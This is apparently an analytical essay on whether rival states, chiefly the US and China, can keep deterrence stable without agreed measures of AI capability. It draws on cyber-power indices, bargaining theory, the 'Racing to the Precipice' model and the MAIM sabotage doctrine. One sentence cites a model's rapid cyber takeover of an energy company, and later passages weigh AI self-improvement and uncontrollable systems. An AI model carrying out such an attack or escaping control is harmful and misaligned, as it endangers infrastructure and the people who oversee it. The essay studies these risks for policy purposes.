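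Suppose two states each need 60 days to reassemble their nuclear weapons, and one starts secretly. If the other notices after five days and starts at once, the first will be the only nuclear power for five days. If reassembly takes only six days, the first state still has a five-day monopoly, but the second has one day instead of 55 to negotiate, threaten or attack before the monopoly begins. Both states would be safer if they could protect their components well enough to rebuild after an attack, because a few days' monopoly would then be worth much less.

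Whether AI converts faster than this depends on the use. A government can copy a model's weights quickly, and a cyber unit that already has the chips, staff and a list of targets might start using a new model within days. The attack may then take only hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy did. A rival might see none of the preparation and notice only after the conversion was complete. Uses that require new drones, factories or trained officers take much longer, and certification alone can take longer than rebuilding a virtual arsenal.

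A state may also know less about its AI than about its stored warheads. It has good reason to expect a reassembled warhead to work if the design has been tested, but it may have little idea how a new model rushed into service during a crisis will perform against a real enemy. That uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before attacking. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is also less likely to attack pre-emptively if it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's AI. The most dangerous uses are therefore those that a rival can field quickly and in secret, and that both governments trust enough to act on.

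### Whether AI has to spread before it matters

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that which country gains power from a technology depends on how widely each country spreads it through its economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve many industries but take decades to do so. Germany led the United States in parts of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but America trained more mechanical engineers and spread new manufacturing methods more widely. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but it did not overtake the United States, as many people had expected it to. Ding attributes this largely to the wider use of computers in American industry and the larger supply of Americans trained to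 work with them.

By this reasoning, a lead of a few months in the best model matters little if companies and agencies need ten years to use it well. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise calls the competition a diffusion marathon and argues that the United States is training for the wrong race. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) would also subtract losses from accidents, misuse and disruption from each country's gains. A country that adopted AI more slowly but handled failures better could then have a larger net gain.

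Ding's argument does not necessarily favour China. In a 2023 article, he found that China scored much lower on measures of adopting technology than on measures of inventing it. His data predate the spread of chatbots, so The Cipher Brief could be right about AI, but its figures for users and downloads are not enough to show that it is.

The opposing argument is that some abilities matter before they spread through the economy. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power in 1945 without passing through the economy. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, from 2030, AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and submarines that their designers expected to stay hidden for decades might no longer be safe. They also suggest that AI could plan more moves ahead than an enemy. If a plan becomes disastrous only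 at its tenth step, an opponent who can see twelve steps ahead could use it to trap a general staff that can see only eight.

These examples differ in how much work remains after the AI has finished. Undersea sensors must still be built and deployed, which depends on the industry and skilled workers that Ding emphasises. Good military advice needs a staff that trusts it and forces able to carry it out. Hacking needs the least further work, because the model's output can itself be the attack. Ding's evidence is strong for economic strength over decades, but none of his cases involved a technology that could be used against a rival's networks the week it was finished. A country could lose the long-term competition and still be dangerous in a crisis if damaging those networks gave it an advantage it could use.

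### Companies that know before governments do

During the Cold War, each government owned its nuclear weapons and employed the people who knew how well they worked. Private companies own the American frontier AI models and pay for most of the research. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

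The American government often learns what a model can do from its developer. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council on technology and science, was less friendly about how Washington heard of Anthropic's Mythos. He said the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and more or less announced that he had created a cyber weapon (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

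The government can still stop a company from selling a model. In June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the administration approved. The companies also choose customers themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how their access programmes help determine which defenders get the strongest tools.

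A rival therefore has to estimate how a company and its government will behave towards each other. If Beijing assumes Washington directs its AI companies, it may mistake a commercial delay for a sign of a secret military programme. If it assumes the companies are independent, it may underestimate how quickly Washington could take control of their chips and models in a war.

Government reviews reduce this uncertainty only for some models. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for examining advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The Chinese government also reviews models before release. A model that its developer keeps for internal use might never go through either review, even if it is the most capable model in the country.

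## Cyber power as a precedent

Governments have competed in computer networks for more than two decades without knowing how strong their rivals are. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) treats cyber power as a country's ability to use cyber capabilities for its national objectives, which include spying, sabotage and protecting its own networks. No treaty limits these capabilities, and outsiders can't count them well. Cyber rivalry is therefore the closest existing case to an AI rivalry in which states have no agreed unit for measuring capability.

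### The life of one exploit

Cyber weapons are harder to count than tanks because, as Voo and colleagues point out, it is difficult even to decide what a cyber weapon is. The obvious candidate is an exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do what the attacker wants. In a hypothetical case, State A's analysts find a flaw in a program that lets staff log in from home, and 400 government networks in State B run some version of it.

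| Month | Event | Networks the exploit can open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts find the flaw but have no working exploit | 0 |
| 3 | Engineers finish an exploit for version 7, which 300 networks run | 300 |
| 9 | Half of those networks move to version 8, which lacks the flaw | 150 |
| 12 | State A uses the exploit to spy on one ministry | 150 |
| 14 | The ministry discovers the intrusion, and the program's maker publishes a patch | 150 |
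| 15 | Two-thirds of the remaining networks install the patch | 50 |
| 24 | Only a few neglected networks are still unpatched | 5 |

A counting rule would record one exploit for State A from month 3 onwards, even though the number of networks the exploit could open fell from 300 to 5. State A lost access to half of the networks because State B updated its software for unrelated reasons, and to most of the rest because State A used the exploit once and got caught. An attack on one ministry can lead to a patch for every network, whereas firing a missile at one silo doesn't protect the others. The exploit would also have been useless from the start against a third state that ran a different program.

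The patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so State A may keep its access to the ministry. It also reveals the flaw, because criminals and other governments can compare the old and new versions of the program. They can then write their own exploit and attack networks that have not yet installed the patch.

An exploit that nobody uses can last much longer. In a 2017 RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. Their data may not represent government arsenals, but the wide range suggests that even an owner who knows how many exploits it has cannot be sure how many will work next year.

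### When to show a secret capability

A government cannot deter a rival with a capability that the rival has never heard of, but revealing the capability may help the rival defend against it. Brendan Green and Austin Long examined this trade-off in "Conceal or Reveal?", published in *International Security* in the winter of 2019–20. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the rival could not easily counter it once it knew, or if the state has another way to do the same job, and otherwise to conceal it.

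A navy gives away little by hinting that it can follow enemy submarines if the enemy would need ten years to build quieter ones, but a government that describes an exploit may lose it within weeks. Green and Long's reasoning implies that governments should advertise that they have cyber forces but hide the tools. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) reports a similar pattern, in which Western democracies have started to share more about their military cyber capabilities, partly to deter adversaries, while most states probably still hide their covert ones. However, a general announcement is weak evidence of strength, because a state with few working tools could make the same one.

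An AI model that finds flaws stays useful longer than an exploit because it can look for new flaws after the old ones are patched. AISI could publish Claude Mythos Preview's cyber results without making the model less capable. A state trying to deter a rival would lose less by demonstrating such a model than by demonstrating an exploit, although the demonstration might encourage the rival to build or steal something similar.

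### The Belfer Center's index

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, ranked 30 countries in 2020 and again in 2022. Voo and her colleagues first scored how much each government wanted to achieve certain objectives through cyber means, based on its strategies, public statements and known operations. They then scored its capability for each objective with public data on such things as military cyber staff, technology companies and internet use. A country's score on an objective is

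intent × average capability

and the 2022 total is the sum over eight objectives. A secretive country with a capability of 80 and an apparent intent of 0.2 would score 16 on an objective, while an open one with half the capability and an intent of 0.9 would score 36.

The capability indicators share a common scale on which the lowest country scores 0 and the highest 100, so each score is relative to the other countries. If the largest cyber force has 10,000 people and the smallest has none, a country with 5,000 scores 50. If the largest force grows to 20,000, that country's score drops to 25 even though it still has 5,000 people.

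The United States came first and China second overall in both editions. Their ranks on the separate objectives were less steady.

| Objective | US, 2020 | US, 2022 | China, 2020 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence | 4 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Controlling information | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foreign intelligence | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Commercial gain | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
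| Destructive attack | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| International rules | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

China fell from first to twenty-first in the index's defence ranking in two years. Its defences are unlikely to have deteriorated that much. Some indicators changed between the editions, and Voo and colleagues warn against treating the 2022 index as a linear step from the first. A government that used the index to judge whether China's networks were vulnerable would have reached opposite conclusions in 2020 and 2022.

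The researchers acknowledged that they had to estimate the size of military cyber forces for nine of the 30 countries, for instance from countries with similar populations and economies. They also could not measure how technically complex attacks were, and in 2020 a crude attack could earn the same score as a sophisticated one. An operation adds to a country's score only if someone detects it and publicly attributes it, so a country can score higher because its operations were exposed. Voo and colleagues suspected that secrecy had lowered Israel's rank. In 2022 Israel ranked nineteenth, eleven places below Vietnam.

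Other indices ranked countries quite differently. Voo and colleagues compared theirs with a 2018 ranking by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and a 2011 ranking by the Economist Intelligence Unit and Booz Allen Hamilton. Britain came first in both, and China was not in the top ten of either. The 2018 ranking measured commitment to domestic cyber security, based partly on governments' own answers, and the 2011 index left out offensive capability.

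### The IISS assessment

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, spent two years assessing 15 countries for *Cyber capabilities and national power* (2021), using expert judgement rather than a formula. It sorted the countries into three tiers. Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) lists the seven categories it assessed: strategy, command, intelligence, digital dependence, security, global leadership and offensive capability. A second volume brought the total to 25 countries, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*.

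IISS put the United States alone in the first tier and China in the second, along with Russia, Britain, Israel and others, but thought China was the country best placed to move up. Free Malaysia Today's *China's cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021) reports that IISS expected China to need at least a decade to catch up because of its poor security and weak intelligence analysis. South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace* reports that IISS attributed American superiority mainly to the relative standing of the two countries' digital economies.

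IISS could not observe secret capabilities either. It said American offensive capability was probably the most developed in the world, but that its full potential was "largely undemonstrated". The experts were therefore judging the United States partly on operations that nobody outside the government had seen.

Both groups put the United States ahead of China but disagreed about how far ahead. The Belfer Center measured how many objectives a state pursues and can achieve. China did well on this measure because it uses cyber means for almost everything, including surveillance of its own citizens. IISS looked for strength in every category, so China's weak defences counted heavily against it. Which result is more correct depends on what the reader thinks cyber power is for.

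In *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, Beecroft (2021) objects to ranking China and the United States at a single moment. Many Chinese operations collect information or access that may become useful years later, so their value is not yet known. He also argues that China is more concerned with controlling information than with controlling cyberspace, and tries to avoid direct confrontation. If so, a direct comparison with the United States could miss what China does best.

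The US and Chinese governments may roughly agree about who is ahead in cyber power. Vavra reported in CyberScoop that, according to the US Defense Department, China believed its cyber capabilities and personnel lagged behind America's. IISS's *Great Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (2022) also describes Chinese leaders as recognising a serious lag when Xi announced that China would become a cyber power. These are Western accounts of Chinese thinking, and neither shows that the governments agree on the size of the gap.

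### Skill, organisation and the cost of Stuxnet

Rebecca Slayton's "What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?" (*International Security*, winter 2016–17) argues that cyberspace as a whole has no balance between attack and defence. A balance exists only between two particular opponents, and depends on what each stands to gain from its operations and what those operations cost. The paper disputes the view, common among officials, that cyberspace favours the attacker because the attacker needs only one way in while the defender has to protect everything.

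The costs of cyber attack and defence depend mainly on skill and organisation. A team that manages complicated software well can attack or defend cheaply, while a badly run one can waste a large budget. Slayton thinks attackers have often succeeded because defenders managed their systems poorly and attackers had simpler goals. Copying files from a careless company, for example, is much easier than making a machine break in a precise way.

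Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The attackers had to learn how the plant's equipment worked, reach computers not connected to the internet, and damage the centrifuges without alerting the operators. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend against it. But she also estimates that each side thought the benefits were about a hundred times its costs. Even doubling the cost was therefore unlikely to deter either side.

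Neither the American nor the Israeli government has acknowledged the operation, so the estimate is rough. It also comes from a single, unusually difficult case. Even so, the case makes counting exploits or cyber troops look less useful, because the same tools and people can achieve very different results under different management. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing US Cyber Power* (2026) concludes with high confidence that American cyber capabilities lead the world, but finds with moderate confidence that the split of authority among military, intelligence and civilian agencies makes it harder to coordinate a response to cyber incidents.

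AI could change Slayton's argument by supplying some of the skill. A state that once needed years to train a team might get similar work from a model, so its number of experts would be a worse guide to what it could do. Attackers would still need to know their target, and defenders would still have to install patches.

### Rivalry without arms control

Governments have agreed on voluntary norms at the United Nations and on some confidence-building measures. In 2015, the United States and China also each promised not to steal trade secrets to benefit their companies, but none of these commitments limits the cyber capabilities a state may build.

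In a 2018 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan gave several reasons for the lack of a cyber arms control treaty: states cannot measure their relative strength, they are uncertain about the military effects of cyber tools, and they would struggle to monitor compliance. These reasons resemble the premises of the argument that rival states cannot hold a stable balance of AI capability.

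Inspection is a particular problem because an exploit stops working once the flaw it uses is fixed. An inspector who examined State A's exploit could tell State B how to fix the flaw, so State A could lose the weapon by declaring it. Governments also disagree about what an agreement should cover. Russia and China have wanted to include information that they regard as politically dangerous, but Western governments see this as an excuse for censorship. And many states find cyber operations too useful to give up.

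Rival states have often used their cyber capabilities against the United States. Beecroft lists the theft of secret data on the F-35 fighter, the 2015 theft of sensitive data on millions of people connected to the US government, and the mass break-in to Microsoft's email servers discovered in 2021. In December 2020, American officials found that Russia's foreign intelligence service had used SolarWinds software to get into government networks. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Harding told a congressional subcommittee that the United States had failed to deter such attacks even though its offensive capabilities were strong and perhaps unmatched, and she described its responses as muted.

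Others think deterrence has had modest effects. *How can small states deter cyberattacks* notes that Estonia has not suffered another nationwide disruption since 2007, despite repeated campaigns linked to Russia. But nobody knows whether Russia tried to cause one and failed, or decided it was not worth trying.

### Why escalation has been rare

None of these operations led to a war between major powers. Researchers have offered several explanations, and each has different implications for AI.

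Cyber operations may be too weak to start a war. They can steal data and interrupt services, but they cannot occupy territory, and victims can usually repair the damage. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine provides some support for this. Russia had much less reason to hold back once it was at war, yet Voo and colleagues described its destructive cyber operations as smaller than expected. Strong Ukrainian defences, foreign help and Russian concern about damage spreading to NATO countries may also explain this. If states hold back mainly because cyber operations are weak, more powerful AI could end that restraint.

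Another explanation is that governments choose cyber operations to avoid war. Officials and experts interviewed for a Chatham House paper often described them as a peacetime substitute for force. A US Cyber Command representative valued being able to have a strategic effect without giving the victim a right to use force in self-defence, and being able to adjust how much harm an operation does. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled an air strike, and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. AI could serve the same purpose if its effects remained limited and governments could control them.

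The public may also react less strongly to cyber attacks than to physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in a 2019 study that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a bombing with the same effects. A leader therefore has more freedom to respond quietly. But survey respondents are not under attack, and public opinion could change after a cyber attack that killed thousands.

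Fear of retaliation with conventional or nuclear weapons may also be restraining states. China could not attack the American power grid and count on Washington to respond only with cyberattacks. If that fear does restrain states, these weapons have kept cyber rivalry within limits, and that rivalry has never had to remain stable without them. They would also restrain states in an AI rivalry unless AI weakened a state's ability to retaliate.

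These explanations are hard to tell apart using the record, since all of them predict many small operations and few large ones. The record also covers a period without a war between the United States and China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says that China's Strategic Support Force, which China has since dissolved, planned to target American military assets and critical infrastructure in a crisis or war. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Holding such access without using it is both a form of restraint and preparation for a possible attack.

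### How far the comparison reaches

The cyber record is evidence against the claim that rivals need an agreed measure of strength to coexist. The best public estimates of China's cyber power ranged from a close second to a decade behind the United States, and the two countries coexisted without their leaders settling the question. They had no treaty on cyber weapons, but victims of espionage and sabotage had little protection.

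Rival cyber powers could coexist more easily because their mistakes were usually survivable. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. A government that underestimates a rival's hackers can lose secrets and money, but it can still improve its defences afterwards.

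A single misjudgement could do more damage in an AI rivalry than in a cyber rivalry if it let one state disarm another or release a system that nobody could control. Suppose rivals seriously misjudge each other 20 times over several decades. If each mistake has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing irreversible damage, they have a 98 per cent chance of avoiding any such damage. If the risk per mistake is 5 per cent, that chance falls to 36 per cent. The cyber record provides little evidence of which risk is closer for AI, because few cyber operations could have caused losses on that scale.

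## Deterrence when rivals misjudge each other's strength

Rivals in cyberspace have misjudged each other's strength for years without a major war, but mistakes about military strength have helped start wars. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength and usually end when fighting has brought them to agree. If both governments expect to win, neither will offer the other enough to keep the peace. Blainey also thought a clear gap in strength was safer than equality, because nearly equal rivals can each find reasons to expect victory.

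His claim supports the premise that deterrence requires rivals to roughly agree on how strong each of them is. It also suggests that the lack of a unit for AI capability is dangerous, since two governments that trust different benchmarks could both believe they are ahead.

### Why rational states go to war

James Fearon's article "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) starts from the puzzle of why rivals fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them, which means there should normally be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects to gain 50 from fighting and B expects 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

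Now suppose A puts its chance of winning a war at 75 per cent and B puts its own at 60 per cent. War would cost each side 10 per cent of the prize, so A will not accept less than 65 per cent of it and B will not accept less than 50 per cent. These minimums add up to 115 per cent, so no settlement can satisfy both. In general, no settlement is possible when the two estimates add up to more than 100 per cent plus the combined cost of war as a percentage of the prize.

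The rivals could compare their evidence, but each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, which is Fearon's first mechanism. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about an even chance. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they would have dismissed a claim of strength as a bluff, and the details that might have convinced them would have revealed Japan's plans.

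In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans came to believe there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was far ahead. Better measurement settled who was ahead but did not calm the rivalry. American officials announced the result, exposing Khrushchev's bluff, and many historians count this exposure among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

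### Promises that a growing power cannot keep

Fearon's second mechanism can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength. Suppose a territory is worth 100 a year for two years, each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner keeps the territory for the remaining time. State B has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year, because State A is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 130 to B (0.7 × 200 − 10). If B waits, it could get at most 100 this year, if A let it have the whole territory. Next year A could gain 80 by fighting (0.9 × 100 − 10), so it would leave B no more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to B, so B attacks now.

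Both would do better if A left B 35 next year. B would then get 135 instead of 130, and A would get 65 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. But B cannot rely on A's promise to do this, because by then A will be strong enough to take more.

Better tests of AI would help with the first mechanism but not the second, which they might even make worse, because B would then know exactly how long it has left to attack. The danger depends on the size of the coming shift in power. If B's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 60 per cent, the two states could easily find a settlement. A small, steady lead in AI therefore creates much less of this danger than a lead that one government expects to grow large enough for the leader to disarm its rivals or dictate to them.

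Researchers have applied the same reasoning to advanced AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had such an advantage. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first, none of which concerns who is stronger today.

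RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever its rival does. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. In the standard version of that game, the players know all the payoffs, so their choice of sabotage does not result from ignorance of each other's position.

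### Doubt that restrains an attacker

Uncertainty can also prevent a war. Suppose a planner has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten enemy submarines before it can fire. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is only 60 per cent. Even if each search had a 99 per cent chance of success, there would be a 10 per cent chance that at least one submarine survived, and one submarine can destroy several cities.

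Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it. Many strategists worry that AI will help an attacker find hidden missiles and submarines. Geist points out that the defender can also use AI to design decoys and feed false information to the attacker's sensors. An attacker that cannot trust its information about the enemy has a reason to hold back. But deception could also help an attacker by hiding its preparations.

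Israel has kept its enemies uncertain in a different way for decades. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although nearly every government believes it does, and its enemies can only guess what would make it use them. Egypt and Syria attacked anyway in 1973, but concentrated on territory that Israel had occupied six years earlier. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities, but armed them with conventional warheads rather than chemical ones. Israel's presumed arsenal may explain this restraint, but so may other factors, such as the limits of the Egyptian army.

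Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons ended in an American invasion in 2003. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had been unwilling to show how little remained of his weapons programmes because he feared looking weak to Iran. The American government had been convinced that he still had banned weapons.

Uncertainty about whether a rival could retaliate discourages an attack, but uncertainty about what the rival will be able to do if left alone can encourage one. In 2026 the United States and China face both. Neither can be sure of destroying all the other's nuclear weapons, and neither knows how far the other's AI will have advanced in two years. Deterrence can work even if they disagree about how strong each other's AI is, as long as uncertainty about retaliation outweighs uncertainty about the rival's future capabilities.

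### A race in which knowing more is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

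Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. The leader then chooses a safety level of

Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than this, the follower could win by taking fewer, and would gain from doing so. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90 per cent risk. Near-parity is the most dangerous position in the model, because a small cut in safety can change who wins.

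Teams that know less may take more care. The table gives the risk for two teams when e is 1 and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 4.

| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability cannot tell whether skimping on safety would decide if it wins, so it has less reason to skimp. But knowing more can also lower the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when teams know nothing, 78 per cent when they know only their own capability, and 67 per cent when they also know their rival's.

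The model leaves out a good deal, including repeated choices, attacks and agreements between the teams. It is still a useful warning against assuming that every exchange of information between the United States and China would reduce the danger, particularly if it showed them to be almost level.

Information about the risk itself may help more. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, restraint depends on both states judging the danger the same way. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the states also need common knowledge of that shared judgment and a way to verify each other's restraint.

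### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), predicting that rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would threaten to disable the project and, if necessary, do so. It might begin with cyberattacks and go on to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate.

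Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other after being attacked. A state that retaliates against a nuclear attack is responding to explosions on its own territory. Under MAIM, a state must act before the dangerous AI exists, based on an estimate of what is happening in foreign data centres, so misjudgement matters more.

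MAIM would also give states a reason to understate their AI capability, since looking strong could invite sabotage. Khrushchev, by contrast, exaggerated his missiles to look too strong to attack. Companies would still want to impress investors and customers, so a rival could receive exaggerated claims from companies and understated ones from their government.

### Four obstacles to observing a rival

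In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold identifies four reasons governments might fail to see what MAIM requires them to see.

1. Chips, compute and data centres may be poor proxies for progress.
2. Progress may come in bursts that are too fast for intelligence agencies.
3. Many laboratories, some with several sites, share the work.
4. Spying can itself provoke a rival.

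DeepSeek-R1 illustrates the problem with proxies, because a count of China's chips would have given American officials little warning of it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released this reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. AI Frontiers says that it cost much less to develop than American frontier models, and that its developers partly credited better algorithms. It shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

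DeepSeek's R1 came as a surprise partly because people had overlooked the company's earlier releases. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published V3, the model underneath it, in December. Some commentators then exaggerated DeepSeek's achievement. They compared American companies' total spending with DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million, which covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. R1 also came about four months after OpenAI's first public reasoning model, so it did not put China ahead. Within a few weeks, people who relied on the headlines could have underestimated China and then overestimated it.

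Rivals find it harder to correct their misjudgments of each other's strength when AI advances quickly and many laboratories are developing it. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival had understood the first reports. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. He thinks spying is easier for China because American companies have poor security, although American analysts benefit from China's open models.

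Spying can provoke a rival because an agent who finds out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also steal the methods for building it. The rival cannot easily tell which the agent came to do. It would probably respond with more secrecy, which would make its progress harder to estimate accurately.

### What an alarm is worth

Arnold distinguishes between false negatives, in which a government misses a real danger, and false positives, in which it sees one that isn't there. For instance, the United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was close to a breakthrough, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

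False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the intelligence is good. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is near a dangerous threshold, and that an intelligence agency raises the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the rival is near it and 10 per cent of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the rival is near the threshold in 50, and the agency detects 40 of them. In the other 950, it raises 95 false alarms. An alarm is therefore correct in 40 out of 135 cases, or about 30 per cent of the time.

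| Change from the original case | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Agency detects every real case | 34% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 81% |
| Prior chance falls from 5% to 1% | 7% |
| A second, independent alarm | 77% |

Reducing false alarms makes a warning far more reliable than catching every real case does. A second source also helps a great deal, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first source's. For example, two agencies that both count chips will make the same mistake about a cloud service.

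A government might still sabotage a rival after one alarm, even if the chance of a real breakthrough is only 30 per cent. Suppose that failing to stop a real breakthrough would do the government 100 units of harm, and that sabotage always works but would do it 20. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breakthrough is above 20 per cent, so one alarm is enough, even though 70 per cent of the attacks would hit a rival that was nowhere near the threshold. If retaliation raised the harm from sabotage to 50 units, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent, and the government should wait for a second source.

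Military forces have already come close to acting on an AI system's mistake. According to an analysis in *The National Interest* reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, an AI-assisted American intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East in September 2026 and stated that it carried material linked to a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the information was wrong.

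### The dispute over MAIM

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique of MAIM for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks. They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter, because a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, any chance of escaping detection, such as the one in five left by an 80 per cent detection rate, is a reason to race.

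Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they attribute these dangers to the race for superintelligence and not to MAIM, since frightened states would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. They argue that MAIM would at least add warnings, gradual escalation and inspections. They also think racing would hurt a state determined to do it even if nobody attacked, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

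This answer is reasonable for governments already inclined to attack but less convincing for others. A government that has prepared sabotage and assigned officials to look for warning signs has more opportunities to act on a false warning.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that AI systems could improve themselves into superintelligence within days or weeks of taking over AI research, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this takes months to years. They want to treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line, an act that would justify sabotage, but deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat by shutting down the power grid.

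That example better supports keeping the response ambiguous than keeping the facts ambiguous. Both governments would know if the American grid went down, but they might not agree on whether an AI company had crossed from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research. Anthropic's ratings of that work depend on its own model.

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more optimistic that states would have warning of a rival's advances. AI capabilities have improved fairly steadily, so a large, sudden jump would be surprising. Even a rapid acceleration would probably last months or years, and China could track it because American companies are unlikely to be secure enough to keep its spies out.

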